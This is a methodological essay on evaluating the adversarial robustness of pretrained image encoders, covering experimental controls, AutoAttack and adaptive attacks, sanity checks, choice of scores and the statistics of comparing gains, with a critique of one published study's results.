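A full design for one architecture has four encoders: one with random weights, one pretrained on labels, one with standard self-supervised pretraining and one with adversarial self-supervised pretraining. Researchers train each encoder in four ways, using either linear probing or full fine-tuning on either clean or perturbed images. This gives 16 networks. Testing each network on clean images and against one attack gives 32 scores per dataset.

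| Comparison | Claim it could refute |
|---|---|
| Self-supervised encoder and random weights | Pretraining supplied useful features |
| Self-supervised and supervised encoders | Learning without labels made the features more robust |
| Adversarial and standard self-supervised pretraining | The attack in pretraining made a difference |
| Clean and adversarial fine-tuning of one encoder | The encoder's robustness does not depend on adversarial fine-tuning |
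| Frozen and fully fine-tuned versions of one encoder | The pretrained features are enough without further changes |

An encoder with random weights is a baseline that is easy to forget. Even when frozen, it passes on some information about the image, which a linear classifier can use to do better than chance. If the classifier reaches 40% accuracy on a ten-class task with the random encoder and 70% with a pretrained one, pretraining accounts for only 30 of the 60 points above chance. With full fine-tuning, starting from random weights is the same as training from scratch, the baseline that He and colleagues used.

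The supervised encoder should have the same architecture and pretraining images as the self-supervised one. Otherwise, a difference in results could come from the architecture or the images. A smaller study can leave out some experimental conditions, but it needs to keep those that could refute its claim.

### Matching data, updates and tuning

All the networks should train on the same labelled examples. For adversarially written data, randomly assigning writers to the datasets, as Kaushik and colleagues did, makes the groups of writers comparable.

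Matching the amount of training is harder, because adversarial updates need much more computation. With ten attack steps, 50 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning take about as much computation as 500 clean epochs, so researchers can match the number of updates or the computation, but not both. Matching updates is better for studying what the network learns from each kind of data, while matching computation is better for deciding which kind to use in practice.

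Unequal tuning can also make equally good methods score differently. Suppose a method's scores across settings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of 4 random settings will score about 1.03 points above the mean and the best of 16 about 1.77 points above it, so the extra trials add about 0.7 points. The slower networks in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* may have been at this kind of disadvantage.

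Researchers should choose settings and stopping points on a separate validation set. If they care about robust accuracy, they should attack the validation images too.

### Holding out attacks, datasets and tasks

Carlini and colleagues warn against testing only with the attack used in training, even if it is the strongest one known, because the network may have adapted to that attack alone. To support claims of general robustness, they suggest testing on rotated and shifted images, everyday damage such as blur, and increasing amounts of random noise, none of which should be included in training.

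It helps to change one thing at a time. A researcher could first test a new attack on the original dataset, then the original attack on a new dataset, and then the new attack on the new dataset. The DINO experiments with segmentation and depth changed the tasks and the perturbation limit together, which made the failures hard to explain.

A test is no longer held out once researchers use its results to adjust their method. They should therefore reserve at least one attack and one dataset for a single final test.

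### Overlap with the pretraining data

A new dataset may also contain images that the encoder saw in pretraining. Li and colleagues note that linear probing usually uses a subset of the pretraining data. This is a reasonable way to compare pretraining methods, but it can't show whether the features are useful beyond that dataset.

Overlap with the test images is more serious. It can easily go unnoticed in self-supervised learning, since a large collection of unlabelled images may include the test images of a well-known dataset. If a share $q$ of the test images appeared in pretraining, the measured accuracy is

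$$a = q\,a_{\text{seen}} + (1-q)\,a_{\text{new}}$$

If 10% of the test images also appeared in the pretraining data, and an encoder scores 70% on those and 50% on the rest, its overall accuracy is 52%. The extra 2 points are as large as many of the gains in these experiments. Much of this effect may cancel out when comparing two encoders pretrained on the same images, but it may not if one learned from ImageNet and the other from a much larger collection.

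To find overlap between the pretraining and test data, researchers can use the features of a separate encoder to search the pretraining data for the nearest matches to each test image, then check the closest pairs by eye. This also finds cropped and resized copies. For text, they can search for long strings of words that appear in both datasets. They can then report accuracy separately on the test examples that don't appear in the pretraining data. If the pretraining data is secret, the safest choice is a test set collected after pretraining ended.

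Information can also leak through a second model, such as the ImageNet encoder that supplied AdvCL's groups.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

When an attack fails on an image, either no harmful perturbation exists within the limit or the attack missed one. Robust accuracy is the same in both cases, so a weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is.

PGD can fail because of numerical rounding. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 400 and every other class a score of 0. The probability of the correct class is then so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss becomes exactly zero, so PGD leaves the image unchanged. Dividing all the scores by 100 would give PGD a usable gradient without changing any of the network's answers.

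Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this problem on a published CIFAR-10 network. They proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 10, 6 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −4/8, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at −0.5. The loss is positive when the network gives a wrong answer.

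AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in the same paper, combines four attacks with fixed settings.

| Attack | How it searches |
|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Follows the gradient of the usual loss for 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD with DLR | Pushes the image towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, with 100 steps for each |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that turns the answer into each of those nine classes |
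| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients |

APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation limit and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

An image counts as correct only if the network withstands all four attacks. For one published CIFAR-10 network with 79.28% clean accuracy, accuracy under the attacks in the table was 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%. FAB had no effect. The combined accuracy was 18.50%, lower than under any single attack, because the attacks succeeded on partly different images. Carlini and colleagues also recommend taking the worst result for each example before averaging.

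Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for 48 of them, and more than 10 points lower for 13. The drop was modest for ordinary adversarial training. For example, the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test rather than a final one.

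An attack's effectiveness also depends on the software library that implements it. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored attacks by how close each came to the best result from all the attacks they tested, with 100% meaning that it matched that result. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

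### Attacks adapted to the model

A fixed set of attacks can overestimate the robustness of a model with unusual components. One defence, called Ensemble Everything Everywhere, applies random transformations to an image at several resolutions and combines the results from different layers. Its developers, who used one such set of attacks, AutoAttack, in their evaluation, claimed robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes an attack designed for this model, which lowered those accuracies to 11% and 14%. The defence had made the model's gradients misleading, a problem known as gradient masking.

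Researchers adapt an attack by looking for what might make standard attacks fail and working around it. If a model adds random noise, they can average the gradient over many runs. If one of its steps has no usable gradient, they can attack through a smooth approximation of that step. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), although the original evaluations had already tried adapted attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adapting attacks cannot be automated.

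A standard encoder with a linear classifier has no such components, whether it was fine-tuned on clean or adversarial data, so AutoAttack is a reasonable starting point for most of the comparisons here. Systems such as ZePAD, which combines several encoders by confidence, need an attack on the whole system, including the voting rule.

Researchers can also test the attack itself. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes building a new two-class classifier on the model's existing features so that adversarial examples are certain to exist. If the attack can't find them, it is too weak for that model. This test suits encoders well because it tries the attack on the same features that are being evaluated.

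### Accuracy should approach zero

Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that need no special attack.

| Check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Double the number of attack steps | Accuracy hardly changes |
| Compare one gradient step with many | Many steps do more damage |
| Compare random noise with a gradient attack | Noise does less damage |
| Compare an attack without gradients with one that uses them | The attack without gradients does less damage |
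| Raise the perturbation limit | Accuracy falls or stays the same |
| Remove the limit | Accuracy reaches 0% |

The last check works because an attacker with no limit on pixel changes can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. If some accuracy remains, the attack is faulty. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same plain grey, for example by raising a pixel of 0.1 by 0.4 and lowering one of 0.9 by 0.4. The network must give all these grey images the same answer, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time. Measured accuracy above 10% at this limit is therefore also a warning sign.

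Most networks reach zero long before that, as Chen and colleagues' clean fine-tuned networks did at a limit of 8/255, or about 0.03.

Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient. A network can pass every check and still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has tried.

Measuring accuracy at many limits also gives a fairer comparison than choosing one. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recommend attacks that find the smallest change to each image that makes the network misclassify it, since a single run then gives the accuracy at every limit. Suppose these changes, in units of 1/255, are 3, 3, 9, 9 and 9 for five images on one network, and 5, 5, 5, 5 and 20 on another. At a limit of 4, the second network is more accurate, with 100% of the images right against 60% for the first. At a limit of 8, the second network's accuracy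 falls to 20%, while the first network's stays at 60%.

Such reversals are common. When Scionis and colleagues moved away from the usual limit on total squared change, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking. On ImageNet, with a limit on the change to each pixel value, all ten models shifted by at least two places.

They also point out that AutoAttack can't show how close its result is to the worst case. Their alternative compares a small set of attacks with a much larger pool and adds more attack steps until the gap is small. The small set did at least as well as AutoAttack on most of 13 defences that they had not used to choose the attacks. But the pool contains only known attacks, so the true worst-case accuracy could still be lower.

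### A study that fails the checks

In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) fine-tuned three supervised ImageNet networks on natural images and attacked them with random noise, a single gradient step (FGSM) and PGD. They tried perturbation limits from 0.001 to 0.5 and reported the highest and lowest accuracy under each attack. The table gives clean accuracy and some of the lowest accuracies under attack, in per cent.

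| Network and dataset | Clean | Random noise | One step | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 88.37 | 17.24 | 17.74 | 17.60 |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 86.20 | 32.73 | 12.89 | 14.35 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 92.44 | 40.32 | 23.02 | 23.20 |
| DenseNet, MNIST | 99.66 | 24.68 | 33.24 | 21.23 |
| MobileNet, MNIST | 99.49 | 90.13 | 10.22 | 69.62 |
| ResNet, MNIST | 99.50 | 7.31 | 36.94 | 31.89 |

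DenseNet's three scores on CIFAR-10 differ by at most half a point, which is less than one standard error with 10,000 test images. PGD should do far more damage than random noise and bring a network with no adversarial training close to 0%, but DenseNet still scored 17.60%, which is above the 10% that the grey-image argument allows. The similar scores for noise and a single huge step would not be surprising on their own, because at a limit as large as 0.5 both might ruin the image.

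The limit may have applied to normalised pixel values, which researchers rescale to a standard spread before feeding them to a network. A limit of 0.5 would then be roughly 30/255, and the grey-image argument would no longer apply. But 30/255 is still nearly four times the limit at which the networks that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on clean data had zero accuracy.

DenseNet's highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.76% under noise, 50.79% under one step and 48.71% under PGD, compared with 88.37% on clean images. If those scores came from the smallest limit, 0.001, something other than the attack probably caused most of the loss, because a change of about a quarter of one brightness level on the scale from 0 to 255 should have almost no effect. The attack code might, for example, have resized or normalised the images differently. Running it with a limit of zero would test this, because the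 result should equal the clean accuracy.

Some of the figures may also be copying errors. DenseNet's highest and lowest accuracies under noise are identical to those under one gradient step, to two decimal places, on both CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The text gives MobileNet's clean accuracy as 68.17% to 90.13%, but the table of clean results gives 61.09% to 99.49%. Both figures from the text also appear in the table for random noise.

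These problems affect the study's advice. John and Behmanush conclude that MobileNet defends well on MNIST, where it kept 69.62% accuracy under PGD. A single gradient step lowered its accuracy to 10.22%, so PGD must have missed many harmful perturbations. MobileNet comes second to DenseNet, which kept 21.23%, when judged by the most damaging of the three attacks.

Even if its attacks were correct, the study would not be a test of pretrained features. Its three encoders were all trained with labels and have different architectures, and it includes neither a randomly initialised network nor adversarial fine-tuning.

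### Choosing a score

Which model looks better can depend on how one summarises the results. Suppose two pretrained models have the following accuracies in per cent. The last row gives the average accuracy under attack for the same architecture trained from random weights.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 80 | 40 |
| Attack 1 | 72 | 24 |
| Attack 2 | 9 | 15 |
| Attack 3 | 9 | 15 |
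| From random weights, average under attack | 20 | 9 |

Five common measures then disagree about which model is better.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy under attack | 30% | 18% | A |
| Percentage drop from clean accuracy | 62.5% | 55% | B |
| Points gained over random weights | 10 | 9 | A |
| Ratio to random weights | 1.5 | 2.0 | B |
| Points for rank (one for each attack won) | 1 | 2 | B |

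Average accuracy is the natural choice when all three attacks are equally common. The percentage drop measures the share of its accuracy that a model loses, but it favours models whose accuracy was low to begin with, such as one that gives the same answer for every image.

Percentage points gained and ratios both measure how much pretraining contributes, but ratios become unstable when the baseline is close to zero. Li and colleagues define such a ratio for robust accuracy. When filtered training data raised a contrastive encoder's accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.22% to 1.28%, the ratio was 5.8, although the gain was only about one percentage point. For supervised training the baseline was 0.00%, so the ratio is undefined.

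A model's rank score depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose we add two models that score 50% and 40% on the first attack and less than 9% on the others. If a model gets one point for each model it outperforms on each attack, A now has 7 points and B has 6, although their accuracies haven't changed. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, two versions of the network CoAtNet-2 also swap order when they are compared by the sum of accuracies instead of the rank score.

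The area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation limit uses more of the data, but Cinà and colleagues warn that it also depends on clean accuracy, so it can't fairly compare models whose clean accuracies differ. For claims about features, the accuracy points gained over a matched baseline are usually the easiest to interpret, provided the underlying accuracies are also reported.

### The uncertainty of a difference between gains

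Many claims about pretraining compare two gains. To test whether adversarial fine-tuning helps encoder A more than encoder B, a researcher computes

$$D = (R_{A,\text{adv}} - R_{A,\text{clean}}) - (R_{B,\text{adv}} - R_{B,\text{clean}})$$

where $R$ is robust accuracy after the stated fine-tuning. All four scores contribute error. If the errors are independent and $n$ is the number of test images, the standard error is

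$$\mathrm{SE}(D) = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{n}}$$

where each $p_j$ is one of the four accuracies. With 10,000 images and accuracies near 50%, this is 1.0 percentage point, twice the error of a single score. By comparison, adversarial pretraining accounted for only 0.63 of the 3.83 points that Chen and colleagues gained with Selfie. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point at the usual 5% level, one would need about 78,000 test images.

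Using the same test images for all four networks usually reduces the error. For each image, score every network 1 if it withstands the attack and 0 if not, and calculate $D$ for that image alone. Suppose the result is +1 for 900 images, −1 for 700 and 0 for the remaining 8,400. The average is 0.02, or 2.0 points, and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16 - 0.02^2}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.004$$

or 0.4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 2.8 points.

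This interval covers only the choice of test images. Training the networks again with another random seed changes the classifier's starting weights, the order of the examples and the starting points of the attacks. Suppose five seeds give differences of 0.5, 3.5, 1.0, 3.0 and 2.0 points. The average is still 2.0, but the standard deviation is 1.27, so the standard error from training is $1.27/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.57 points. Combining both sources gives

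$$\sqrt{0.57^2 + 0.40^2} \approx 0.70$$

With only five runs, a cautious 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.78 rather than 1.96. This gives an interval of about 0.1 to 3.9 points, much wider than a single run suggested.

Each seed should rerun every stage of training that the claim covers. If each method has only one pretrained encoder, repeating the fine-tuning shows only how reliable the result is for those two encoders. A claim about the pretraining methods requires repeating the pretraining as well. Likewise, a claim about new datasets in general depends on how much $D$ varies between datasets, which can't be estimated from one dataset, even with thousands of extra images.

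Repeating only the attack captures even less variation. Croce and Hein attacked each network that had random components five times, and the standard deviations of the AutoAttack scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.85 points. These figures measure variation in testing a finished network, so they are of little use for predicting how a newly trained one would perform.

### Reporting every cell

A report should give clean and robust accuracy for every combination of encoder, fine-tuning method, dataset and seed, including those where training failed. If it gives only the best result for each encoder, readers can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning. It should also state the attack's perturbation limit, number of steps, step size and number of restarts, and the software version.

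Publishing whether the model classified each test image correctly takes little space and lets others calculate paired errors for comparisons the original researchers didn't make. Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to release their code and trained networks. In an earlier project, some of Carlini's group spent five times as long rebuilding other people's defences as attacking them.
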